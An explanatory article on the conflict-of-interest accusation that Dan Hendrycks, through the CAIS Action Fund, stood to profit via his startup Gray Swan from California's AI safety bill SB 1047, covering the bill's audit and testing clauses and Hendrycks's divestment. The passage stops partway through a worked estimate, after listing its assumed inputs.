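# Conflict-of-interest allegations against the sponsors of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

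## What was SB 1047, and what does it mean to sponsor a bill?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophes from the most powerful AI systems. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

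Three outside organisations campaigned for the bill as its official sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research charity. The charity's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a startup that makes AI safety tools. In July 2024 critics alleged that Hendrycks stood to make money from the rules he was campaigning for. Critics also argued that the sponsors' funders and advisory ties had compromised the bill. Both charges depend on what the bill would have done, what a sponsor does in California, and who wrote the text.

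### What the bill required

Most AI companies would have had no duties under the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power costing more than $100 million. A company could also become the developer of a covered model by fine-tuning one, which means training it further on new data, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the operation counts by regulation, while the dollar minimums would have stayed in the statute and risen only with inflation. In August 2024 Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, said that no existing model met these thresholds.

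The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it; or other harms of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol setting out its tests and safeguards. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 1 January 2026,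 each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties.

The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill. Developers would have had to send that office a yearly statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

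The bill also protected whistleblowers, included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations. A conflict-of-interest rule barred board members from holding a financial interest in an entity that the board regulated.

### Author and sponsor

The word "sponsor" has caused some confusion in coverage of the bill because it means different things in Congress and in California. In Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*). California calls that person the author. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines an author as the member who introduces a measure, and a sponsor as the legislator, private individual or group "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". Wiener was therefore the author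 of SB 1047, and the outside groups were its sponsors. An outside sponsor has no vote and cannot introduce or amend a bill without a legislator.

Outside groups commonly sponsor bills in California. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) examined the legislature's bill analyses from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40 percent of the bills introduced, and over 60 percent of those that became law, listed a sponsor from outside the legislature. The true share may be higher, because a review of several years of legislation by the public broadcaster KQED found that naming the sponsor was optional, and staffers and lobbyists told its reporters that legislators often refused to do so. Even so, KQED found that 116 of the 120 legislators had carried at least one openly sponsored bill in the 2013–2014 session.

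Many of these groups have something to gain. One of KQED's examples was a bill to make business-friendly changes to California's climate law. The bill's author, Assemblyman Ken Cooley, readily said that he had not written it and was no energy expert. By this standard, it was not unusual for an AI safety group to sponsor an AI safety bill or help draft it. The complaint about Hendrycks was narrower and concerned a private stake in a company that was not a sponsor and was not yet publicly known while the bill was going through the Senate.

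### The three sponsors

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, names the co-sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of CAIS, which was best known at the time for a one-sentence public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a nonprofit that, according to Local News Matters, works to bring young people into the fight against AI harms. Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, a national group that campaigns for cash payments to households and against concentrated corporate power. The allegations about Gray Swan concerned only the Action Fund.

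CAIS needed a separate body because of American tax law. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of its activities. A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) may lobby for its cause without that limit, but its donors generally get no deduction. Many American nonprofits run both kinds of organisation.

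Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in an interview on the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* that CAIS created the fund because it was getting inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, and wanted to do direct policy work that a 501(c)(3) could not do. A charity may do a little lobbying, but co-sponsoring a contested bill for most of a year involves much more than that.

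Accounts differ slightly on whether Wiener's invitation to co-sponsor the bill came before the Action Fund existed. Calvin told Pirate Wires, the technology and politics publication that made the accusation against Hendrycks, that the Action Fund was created after Wiener approached "about being a co-sponsor". Pirate Wires later added an editor's note with a different sequence, in which Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor. In both versions Wiener made the first approach, which counts against any suggestion that CAIS brought a finished bill to a willing legislator, though both rest largely on Calvin's word.

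### Who drafted the bill

According to the California State Senate glossary, the Legislative Counsel, a legal office that serves both houses, drafts all bills and amendments. Formally, then, neither Wiener nor the sponsors wrote SB 1047. The office's lawyers turn other people's ideas into statutory language, so the dispute is about who supplied the ideas and the detail.

Calvin has twice described how the sponsors worked on the bill. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, which Pirate Wires dates to May 2024, he said that Wiener had published an intent bill in 2023 (a placeholder announcing a plan to legislate) and then asked the three groups to help flesh it out. The sponsors gave technical advice and appear to have worked on the wording of amendments, though the transcript is garbled. Wiener and his legislative director had the final say on what went in.

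Calvin gave the second account in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 19 August. He said that the sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's high-level intentions. He added that some legislators defer heavily to staff and outside groups, but that Wiener was closely involved in the details and wanted to be sure he agreed with the approach.

Pirate Wires instead said that the Action Fund "in all but name" wrote the bill, and later that Gray Swan's co-founder "helped draft the regulation that governs it". Its evidence for the first claim was mostly Calvin's own interview, which it quoted, including the part about the final call, before asking whether the distinction was one of semantics. For Hendrycks's personal part, it pointed to a detailed thread in which he explained and defended the bill's provisions soon after its introduction, and to his testimony for the bill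 on 2 July. These show that he knew the bill well and wanted it to pass, but not that he helped write it. Other coverage was more careful. In *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, a report for the news site Semafor, Quach (2024) called him "one of the chief backers" of the plan, which describes support, not drafting.

Calvin has a stake in the matter, so his word alone shouldn't settle it. But he gave his first account about two months before Gray Swan's launch, when he had no accusation of this kind to answer, and his second account matches it. His version also concedes a good deal, since putting in the technical detail is a large share of the work on a technical bill. Kroeger describes California's outside sponsors in general as people or groups that write legislation and find a legislator to carry it. It is therefore fair to say that the Action Fund helped write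 SB 1047, but the evidence Pirate Wires offered does not show that the group wrote the whole bill or that Hendrycks personally was a main drafter.

Other people also changed the text, sometimes substantially. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone. According to Local News Matters, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said she helped add the whistleblower protections. Anthropic, a large AI developer, asked for a list of changes in the summer, and Calvin told 80,000 Hours that a good fraction of them made it into the bill in some form. One change removed the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that earlier drafts would have created.

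The audit duty also has a mixed history. Under the April version, some developers already had to conduct audits "as appropriate". *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its 18 June hearing, lists a firm requirement for outside audits, then set to begin in 2028, among the committee's proposed amendments. The Action Fund may still have originated the idea, since a committee can take up a sponsor's suggestion, but more parties worked on the clause at the centre of the later accusation than the phrase "in all but name" implies.

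### Timeline

Legislators had more information about the alleged conflict of interest at the final votes than when the Senate first voted. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), dates the first Senate vote to 21 May. Senators could then read in the committee analysis that the Action Fund was a co-sponsor, but Gray Swan did not announce itself publicly until eight weeks later. By the final votes at the end of August, the accusation and the divestment were both public.

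| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Wiener publishes SB 294, the intent bill. |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047. |
| 2 April 2024 | The Senate Judiciary Committee hears the bill; its staff analysis names the three co-sponsors. |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes the bill for the first time. |
| 18 June 2024 | The Assembly's privacy committee hears the bill and proposes mandatory outside audits from 2028. |
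| 2 July 2024 | Hendrycks testifies for the bill before a judiciary committee. |
| 16 July 2024 | Gray Swan announces its public launch. |
| 17 July 2024 | Hendrycks replies on social media to suggestions that he has a conflict of interest. |
| Later that week | Pirate Wires publishes its accusation. |
| Later in July 2024 | Hendrycks announces that he is giving up his equity stake in Gray Swan. |
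| 15 August 2024 | Wiener accepts amendments that drop the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state. |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the bill. |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate approves the amended version. |
| 9 September 2024 | The bill goes to the governor. |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it. |

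## What was Dan Hendrycks accused of, and how did he respond?

Gray Swan, a company in which Hendrycks held a stake, announced its public launch on Tuesday 16 July 2024. By Wednesday, people on X were suggesting that he had a conflict of interest, and he was replying to them there. On Friday, the writer Brandon Gorrell set out the accusation at length in Pirate Wires. By the following Thursday, Hendrycks had decided to give up his stake.

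### The accusation

Gorrell (2024), in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, argued that Hendrycks could gain from the bill because he directed CAIS and had also co-founded a company whose products the bill might make more valuable. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hendrycks helped to shape SB 1047, through the CAIS Action Fund and through his own advocacy.
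2. The bill would create demand for safety testing and outside audits of the largest AI models.
3. Gray Swan sells tools that could meet some of that demand.
4. Hendrycks owns part of Gray Swan.
5. Therefore Hendrycks could make money from a market that he helped to create, and could gain power over the AI industry if Gray Swan's methods became the standard for judging whether a model is safe.

Gorrell claimed that Hendrycks was in a position to profit. He did not claim that Hendrycks backed the bill to make money or that he broke any law. He hedged his claim, writing that Gray Swan's tools "may be positioned" to capture some of the demand and that the connections showed "what could be a significant conflict of interest". His headline, however, presented the conflict as a fact.

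Gorrell's evidence for the first step shows campaigning for the bill more clearly than drafting it. According to Pirate Wires, Hendrycks's thread defending the bill also linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their state legislators.

Two parts of the bill could have created demand for Gray Swan's services. Developers had to test their own models under a safety and security protocol, and might have bought tools or hired specialists to do it. They also had to hire an outside auditor. Gorrell emphasized the audits, writing that they would assess a model's "safety and potential harms", which would make them similar to the work of a company that probes models for weaknesses. Hendrycks disputed this description of the audits, and much of the later argument was about whether it was accurate.

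Gorrell was least explicit about ownership. He called Hendrycks a co-founder who "could stand to benefit financially", but never wrote that he held shares. Readers could reasonably infer that he did, since startup founders normally own part of their company. Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) confirmed in a statement on its website that Hendrycks had a financial stake.

The allegation about power is harder to support than the one about money. Gorrell suggested that Gray Swan's tools and assessments could come to define best practice in AI safety, which would have given Hendrycks influence over both the legal duty and the accepted way of meeting it. That would have required Gray Swan to win a large share of the market, regulators or courts to treat its tests as the benchmark, and Hendrycks to have considerable control over their design. Gorrell did not show that any of this was likely. He cited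 Gray Swan's contract with the British government, worth about £129,000, as a sign that the company was already close to regulators. He also suggested that it could sponsor similar legislation in the UK, but gave no evidence that it planned to.

He also wrote that Hendrycks could end up controlling the mechanism for enforcing the standards. That is an overstatement, because the Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047, and a company that sold testing software could not have fined a developer or blocked a release. Near the end of his article, Gorrell called the bill the regulation that "governs" Gray Swan, which is not quite right either. The main duties fell on developers of covered models, and Gray Swan would have been a possible supplier to them.

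The article also leaves unclear whose conflict it was. The summary in Pirate Wires (2024) attributed the possible conflict to "one of the bill's co-sponsors", meaning the Action Fund, but in the body Gorrell attributed it to Hendrycks. Gorrell offered no evidence that the Action Fund or CAIS owned any of Gray Swan, and an organisation does not necessarily stand to gain from its director's private interests. The usual worry in such a case is that the director will steer the organisation towards his own interest, and that was the allegation Gorrell's evidence could support.

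Gorrell also noted that CAIS had received about $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, which he described as the philanthropic arm of effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers by estimated benefit. The argument about Gray Swan does not depend on these grants, because Hendrycks would have owned part of a company that sold AI safety tools even without them.

### Corrections to the article

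Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. Gorrell originally wrote that the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator the bill then proposed, could designate the outside auditors. Pirate Wires acknowledged in an editor's note that this was wrong and that the bill simply allowed third parties to carry out audits.

This correction weakened the accusation considerably, because without a state list of approved auditors, Gray Swan would have had to compete for customers like any other firm. If a state office had picked the auditors, the firms on its list would have had a protected market, and a company with friends among the bill's backers might have hoped to be chosen. Gorrell kept the passage about controlling the enforcement mechanism, although its most direct support had been the mistaken claim that the state would designate auditors.

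The other editor's note, added after Calvin commented to Pirate Wires, changed only the reported order of Wiener's dealings with CAIS and the Action Fund. It has no bearing on whether Hendrycks could profit from Gray Swan.

One copy of the article is also misdated 19 June 2024. Gorrell could not have published it then, because he reports in it that Gray Swan had launched on Tuesday, and the launch was on 16 July. Pirate Wires dates another copy 19 July. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before the launch, while Gray Swan was still in "stealth mode", meaning that it was operating without having announced itself to the public. The June date would wrongly imply that the accusation was already in print when he testified.

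### Hendrycks's first replies

Hendrycks began to answer the charge before Gorrell published. Gorrell quoted two of his replies from X, the first from Wednesday 17 July, but did not name the people who had prompted them. As Pirate Wires quoted them, both replies were about audits and neither mentioned a financial stake.

In the first reply, Hendrycks compared the audits in SB 1047 to the work of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). He wrote that such an audit is more about "did you actually do the stuff you said you did" than about whether the testing was good enough. An accounting firm checks whether a company's accounts are accurate and follow the rules, not whether the company is well run. Similarly, an auditor under SB 1047 would have checked whether a developer had run the tests it had promised to run.

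If Hendrycks was right, the audit duty would have sent work mainly to firms that are good at checking records, whereas Gray Swan's expertise was in finding weaknesses in AI models. The final bill broadly fits his description, because it would have required the outside auditor to check a developer's compliance. But some of the duties the auditor would have checked concerned the quality of testing, so the two kinds of audit were less distinct than the comparison with PwC suggests.

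In the other reply, Hendrycks wrote that offering such audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan. He added that, as an adviser, he was not involved in "any such efforts" there, or in any other project that would offer audits relevant to SB 1047.

### Gorrell's rejoinder

Gorrell called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". His main objection was that Hendrycks had answered too narrow a charge. He argued in Pirate Wires that a firm like PwC could audit a developer's tests only after someone had run them and collected the data, which a tool like Shade, one of Gray Swan's first products, could do. Gray Swan could therefore sell developers services they needed for their safety and security protocols without doing audits itself.

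This was a good reply, because a denial about compliance audits does not cover safety testing. Both of Hendrycks's statements could be true and the bill could still have brought Gray Swan customers. But Gorrell had shown only that this was possible. Whether developers would have bought more from Gray Swan because of the bill depends on what they already did without it, what the bill added, and what else was on sale.

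Gorrell's objections to Hendrycks's wording are less convincing. He pointed out that Hendrycks had denied only that Gray Swan intended or planned to offer audits, not that it would. But nobody can be certain what a young company will sell in future, and an individual adviser can do little more than deny any plan. Gorrell also found it odd that Hendrycks disclaimed involvement in "any such efforts", since the phrase might imply that some existed, but Hendrycks may only have been covering every possibility. Gorrell himself inserted the words about SB 1047 audits into the quotation, in square brackets, to explain what Hendrycks was referring to. That is normal practice, but it makes the exact phrasing a poor basis for accusing Hendrycks of evasion.

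Gorrell had a better point about job titles. Hendrycks had called himself an adviser, while Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". An adviser may have only a loose connection to a company and often has little money at stake in it, while a co-founder usually has much more. Hendrycks's description was accurate, but it left out "co-founder", the part of his title that suggested the ownership people were questioning him about.

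The website also shows that critics learned of the connection from Gray Swan itself, which named Hendrycks as a founder when it launched. This makes it hard to argue that he was trying to keep the link secret after 16 July, but it does not establish what legislators knew in the months before.

### Gray Swan's statement and the divestment

Gray Swan gave a fuller answer on 25 July, saying it was responding because Hendrycks, "one of our advisors", had been associated with SB 1047. It said that it had no position on the bill and that employees who discussed it spoke only for themselves.

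On auditing, Gray Swan went further than Hendrycks, who had spoken of intentions and plans. The company said that it was not an AI compliance auditing company and would not become one, and that it would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. This addressed Gorrell's complaint that nobody had ruled out such a business. A statement on a website would not have prevented Gray Swan from changing its mind, but breaking such a plain promise would have been embarrassing, especially with critics already watching.

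The statement was weaker on Gorrell's main objection. Gray Swan said that its business model was independent of the bill and that it wanted to build products for AI developers of every size, but it did not deny that developers could use its tools for the safety testing the bill required. The plan to sell to developers of every size is some evidence that the company didn't need SB 1047, which would have applied only to developers of the very largest models. Gray Swan might still have gained from the bill, because those developers were also potential customers and probably had the most money to spend.

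According to the announcement, Hendrycks had decided to "divest his entire financial stake" in the company "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict", and would continue as an unpaid adviser without equity. Goldman (2024) wrote in the Fortune report *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had also announced the decision himself on X.

Gray Swan referred to the appearance of a conflict of interest, without admitting that a real one had existed or that the bill would have helped its business. But by mentioning Hendrycks's divestment, the company conceded more than he had before. It confirmed what Gorrell had only implied, that Hendrycks had a financial interest in an AI safety company for at least part of the time he campaigned for SB 1047. He stayed on as an adviser after giving up his shares, and Gray Swan said that it looked forward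 to his "continued contributions to our products and services". Whether giving up the shares was enough depends on how one defines a conflict of interest.

### What is not public

Neither the size nor the value of Hendrycks's stake is public. Most people would worry more about a founder who owns a third of a company than about one who owns one percent, though both have a financial interest. Knowing the stake's value would not have settled the matter either, because shares in a newly launched startup are difficult to price and the concern was about what the bill might have made them worth later.

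The recipient of the stake is also not public. Hendrycks could have divested by selling his shares, giving them to someone else, or surrendering them to the company, and he would have made money only from a sale. Gray Swan announced that he had decided to divest but did not explain how he would do it or when the transfer would be complete.

Some later evidence suggests that he went through with it. When he became an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI in November 2024, Hendrycks said in a statement that Goldman quoted, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." If he was still advising Gray Swan then, this would cover that role too. This is his own account, but it is consistent with what the company had announced in July.

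Gorrell also did not report whether Hendrycks had told Wiener, the other co-sponsors or the legislature's committees about Gray Swan while the company was in stealth mode. Gray Swan did not address the question in its statement, and the known facts don't settle it. If Hendrycks had told Wiener privately, his conduct would be much easier to defend, because Wiener could have taken the interest into account when he weighed the Action Fund's advice. Otherwise, Wiener would have learned of it along with everyone else.

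### How later accounts changed the story

Some of the details became less accurate as other people retold the episode. According to Goldman's summary in Fortune in November, after the veto, critics had objected that Hendrycks was an "investor" in Gray Swan and that the bill would require affected companies to use auditing tools. She also stated as fact that he had played a big role in drafting SB 1047.

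Each of these details makes the connection look closer than the evidence does. Gorrell had called Hendrycks a co-founder. The word "investor" may suggest that he had put his own money into the company, but there is no sign that he had. The bill required developers to hire an outside auditor, not to buy auditing tools of the kind that Goldman said Gray Swan was developing. Hendrycks's personal share of the drafting is unknown. Goldman's article was about Hendrycks's new job at Scale AI and gave the controversy only a few sentences, so some simplification was to be expected. But a reader who knew the story only from her article would have thought that the bill forced companies to buy what Hendrycks was selling.

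Supporters of the bill also made errors, in Hendrycks's favor. After the veto, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an account of the campaign based on anonymous sources who had supported SB 1047. He wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being incorruptible. As proof, he said Hendrycks had given up shares in an AI company worth about $20 million because "trolls" were using them to discredit his lobbying.

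The $20 million figure was wrong, and Alexander corrected it in a footnote after readers questioned it. Hendrycks had given up a stake of unknown value in Gray Swan after people criticised him for holding it, but that stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount", Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten. He had confused it with equity that Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

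The reasons for the two decisions may also have differed. According to Goldman, Hendrycks began advising xAI when Musk founded it in 2023. Neither Alexander nor Goldman gave a date for the equity offer, but if Hendrycks declined it then, he did so before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and before the public knew of Gray Swan, so he could not have been responding to the accusation. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, says he receives a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity from xAI. That supports the claim that he holds no shares in the company, but it cannot confirm that he was offered $20 million of them.

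If Hendrycks turned down $20 million in xAI equity, as he says, that is some evidence that he was not mainly interested in money. But it does not answer Gorrell's argument, which was about the position Hendrycks was in and did not depend on his being greedy. It also does not show what the Gray Swan shares were worth to him. Alexander's footnote only rules out a value close to $20 million.

Alexander left the original sentence in the main text, where the mistaken figure remained easier to find than the correction. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted that sentence and objected to the word "trolls", writing that the critics might be trolls or might be pointing out a real conflict of interest, and that calling them names did not show which. The complaint was fair. Whatever the motives of the people posting on X, Gorrell had published an argument under his own name, and several of its premises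 were true.

Another commenter was harsher, and wrote that Hendrycks had been caught with his hand in the cookie jar and "only then divested". Hendrycks did divest after the criticism, about a week later. But the remark also implies that he had taken something improperly or had been hiding it. Gorrell had alleged neither, and his evidence showed only that Hendrycks had a stake in a company that might have benefited from the bill.

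## Would the bill have brought business to Gray Swan?

Gorrell's argument depends on SB 1047 creating demand for something Gray Swan sold. Most of the debate in July 2024 was about the yearly outside audit, but the requirement that developers test their own models was much closer to Gray Swan's business.

### The audit clause

From 1 January 2026, the final bill would have required developers to get a yearly "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". That section contains almost all of a developer's duties, from cybersecurity and testing to incident reports.

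The bill set few limits on the choice of auditor. An auditor had to be a third party and follow "best practices for auditors". The state's Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for audits, so audits could have gone ahead for up to a year without state rules.

Gray Swan could legally have become an auditor, though it would have had more trouble auditing a developer that used its tests. The bill did not expressly forbid this, but the agency's rules had to protect the independence of the audits, and a firm can hardly give an independent opinion on tests it sold.

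The auditor would have seen the developer's unredacted documents and written a report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures, and how to fix them. The report would also have assessed the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The bill required the lead auditor to sign the report and the developer to publish a redacted copy. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important would have faced civil penalties.

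Much of this resembles a financial audit, as Hendrycks said. But the section also required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor checking compliance would have had to form some view of whether the tests were any good. An accounting firm would probably have needed technical help to do this, and a company like Gray Swan could have supplied it without signing an audit itself.

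### How the audit clause changed

The bill included outside audits from the start, but only as an option. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, required some developers to conduct audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". The Frontier Model Division would also have accredited outside organisations, for three years at a time, to certify that developers were following its standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, describes much the same arrangement.

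The June amendments to the bill would have made audits mandatory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024).

This version was the most valuable to an audit firm. Accreditation would have kept competitors out, and an auditor could have held up a release by withholding its certificate. But this version was soon replaced. The official digest of the 3 July version, available on the bill-tracking site Plural Policy, describes a yearly compliance audit and doesn't mention a certificate or accreditation.

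The start date then moved two years earlier, from 1 January 2028 in the July version to 1 January 2026 in the final bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists only two amendments between those versions, on 19 and 22 August, so the change must have come in one of them.

| Version | Outside audits | Mandatory from |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, as introduced | Audits by third parties "as appropriate"; the state accredits outside certifiers | Not mandatory |
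| 18 June, committee proposal | Certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release | 1 January 2028 |
| 3 July | Yearly independent audit of compliance | 1 January 2028 |
| Final bill | Yearly independent audit, under state rules for auditors | 1 January 2026 |

Committee staff did not explain who had asked for mandatory audits. They presented the change as the committee's own, and at the hearing Wiener thanked the chair and her staff for their intensive work on the bill and said he accepted the committee's amendments, according to the CalMatters transcript. The Action Fund could still have suggested the change. The staff had evidently heard from the sponsors about at least one other clause, because they report in the same analysis what "the author and sponsors" meant by it.

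The reason for the earlier start date is also unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. He listed new rules for auditors and penalties for misrepresentation, but not the new date. If Hendrycks had wanted to make money from the audit requirement, the earlier date would have been the most useful change of the summer, but it came about a month after Gray Swan had announced that he would give up his stake.

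Gorrell may have been relying on an older version of the bill when he made his original mistake about state-designated auditors. The committee had proposed something close to such auditors in June.

None of this fits well with the idea that someone wrote the audit clause with Gray Swan in mind. A legislative committee made audits mandatory, and the legislature then dropped the features that would have protected an auditor from competition. A company hoping to profit from the clause would have wanted to keep those features.

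The February version supports the critics' case better, although the relevant passages are about testing. It required a developer's testing procedure to take account of modifications that "third-party experts" made to the model to bring out its dangerous abilities. In practice, developers would have found this hard to do without outside testers. The bill also gave legal weight to the findings of "capability-testing" organisations cited by federal or state authorities. If one of these organisations had already identified a risk, a developer could not easily claim that it was unforeseeable.

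Someone with a testing company might well have wanted those passages, but so might an AI safety charity with no commercial interest, since independent testing is an obvious request for such a group. Neither passage remained in the final bill, which the sponsors supported anyway.

### The duty to test

Under the final bill, a developer's safety and security protocol had to describe how its tests accounted for later changes to the model, such as further training or the removal of safeguards. Before release, the developer had to run and record the tests and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards every year.

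None of this required a developer to buy anything. A developer could have written its own tests, used free ones or hired a specialist. Its yearly statement to the Attorney General had to give contact details for "any third parties relied upon to validate compliance", but the word "any" suggests there could have been none apart from the auditor.

The bill did give developers reasons to spend more on testing. If the Attorney General took a developer to court, the judge would have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks and whether its protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. If most large developers paid outside specialists to attack their models before release, a developer that relied only on its own staff would have had to justify that choice after an accident, even though the bill didn't require it to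 hire anyone.

It is hard to say how much extra testing the bill would have produced. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected little change, writing that the required assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". If that was right, developers would have done most of the testing without the law. But the committee's staff were defending the bill against the charge that it was onerous, so they had a reason to play down the extra work. They also described only what developers claimed to do, and any developer that was not testing thoroughly would have had to start.

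### What Gray Swan sold

Gray Swan launched with two products, Shade and Cygnet. Shade automatically attacks AI models to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Cygnet is an AI model that the company hardened against such attacks.

Shade fits the bill's testing duties fairly well. A developer that relied on safeguards to stop people from planning cyberattacks with its model would have needed to know whether a determined user could get past them. Automated attacks are one way to find out, and they leave a record of what the tester tried, which would have helped the developer document its tests as the bill would have required.

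Cygnet is a weaker match. The bill applied to companies that train their own very large models, and buying Cygnet would not have made those models safer. These companies might have wanted to license the methods behind Cygnet, but its more natural customer is a business that wants a secure model without training one. SB 1047 would have placed no duty on most such businesses.

According to Gorrell, Gray Swan's UK contract was to provide the British government with "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement" for about £129,000. Under SB 1047, a developer might also have tested how well its model could carry out cyberattacks, since the bill counted large cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms.

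The UK contract weakens part of the company's defense, because it shows that Gray Swan also worked on the kind of danger the bill was about. Gray Swan wrote in its July statement that the company and the bill "look at very different aspects of the problem". This is true of much AI security work. For example, a bank that wants to stop its chatbot from revealing account details has a security problem, but not one that could kill large numbers of people.

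### Three ways the company could have gained

Auditing was the least likely way for Gray Swan to profit from the bill. The bill would have allowed it, but the company had publicly ruled out compliance auditing, and a team that specialises in attacking models has no particular advantage in assessing internal controls. It would have been competing with accounting firms and consultancies that specialise in that work. Auditing also seems a poor choice for a company that had just launched Shade, because it might have lost any developer it audited as a Shade customer.

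The most plausible version of the accusation is that Gray Swan could have sold tests that developers would use to comply with the bill. Gorrell was right that someone has to run the tests before an auditor can check them, but the data could equally have come from a developer's own staff or a competing tool, so Gray Swan would have had to win the business. Even without guaranteed sales, though, a founder with shares could reasonably expect to gain something if the largest AI developers had to take testing more seriously.

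Gray Swan would have had few potential customers under the bill, at least at first. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill. By that estimate, the market did not yet exist, although those involved expected models to keep growing.

Gorrell's largest claim was that Gray Swan might come to define what counts as safe. The February version of the bill would have made this easier. Developers whose models had not passed an initial safety determination would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included best practices "generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". CAIS is a nonprofit with many such experts. If its researchers had helped to establish a testing method as best practice, some developers might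 have had a legal duty to use it, whether or not Gray Swan was the company selling it.

By June the reference to nonprofit experts was gone, and the committee's amendments removed the definition of covered guidance. In the final bill, developers only had to "consider" industry best practices and guidance from the state, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the U.S. AI Safety Institute and other reputable standard-setting organisations. The state could issue its own guidance, but it had to be consistent with that of the two federal bodies. These provisions gave Gray Swan no official role.

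Gray Swan could have gained influence less directly if most large developers had used Shade. Using it would then have become an industry practice, and judges would have compared other developers against it. Gray Swan said that it routinely released software libraries and models to the public. Free tools can spread a company's methods widely but don't bring in much money directly, so Gray Swan could have influenced standards without profiting from them.

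The bill barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from having financial interests in entities that the board regulated, but this ban would probably not have covered a supplier like Gray Swan if it sold tests to developers without developing covered models or performing audits. Someone with shares in such a company might therefore have been eligible for the board's seat for an AI safety expert, where they would have voted on guidance about testing. Other rules required members to be free of outside influence, and the governor and the Senate would have had to agree to the appointment. There is no sign that Hendrycks wanted the seat.

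### A worked estimate

How much money might the testing duty have been worth to a Gray Swan shareholder? Nobody has published the figures needed to answer this, so every input in the following example is an assumption, including the size of the stake:

- 8 developers have covered models.
- Each spends $500,000 a year on outside testing tools and services.
- Gray Swan wins a quarter of that spending.
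- Half of the money Gray Swan receives is spending that would not have happened without the law.
- Investors value the company at ten times its yearly revenue.
- The shareholder owns 10 percent.

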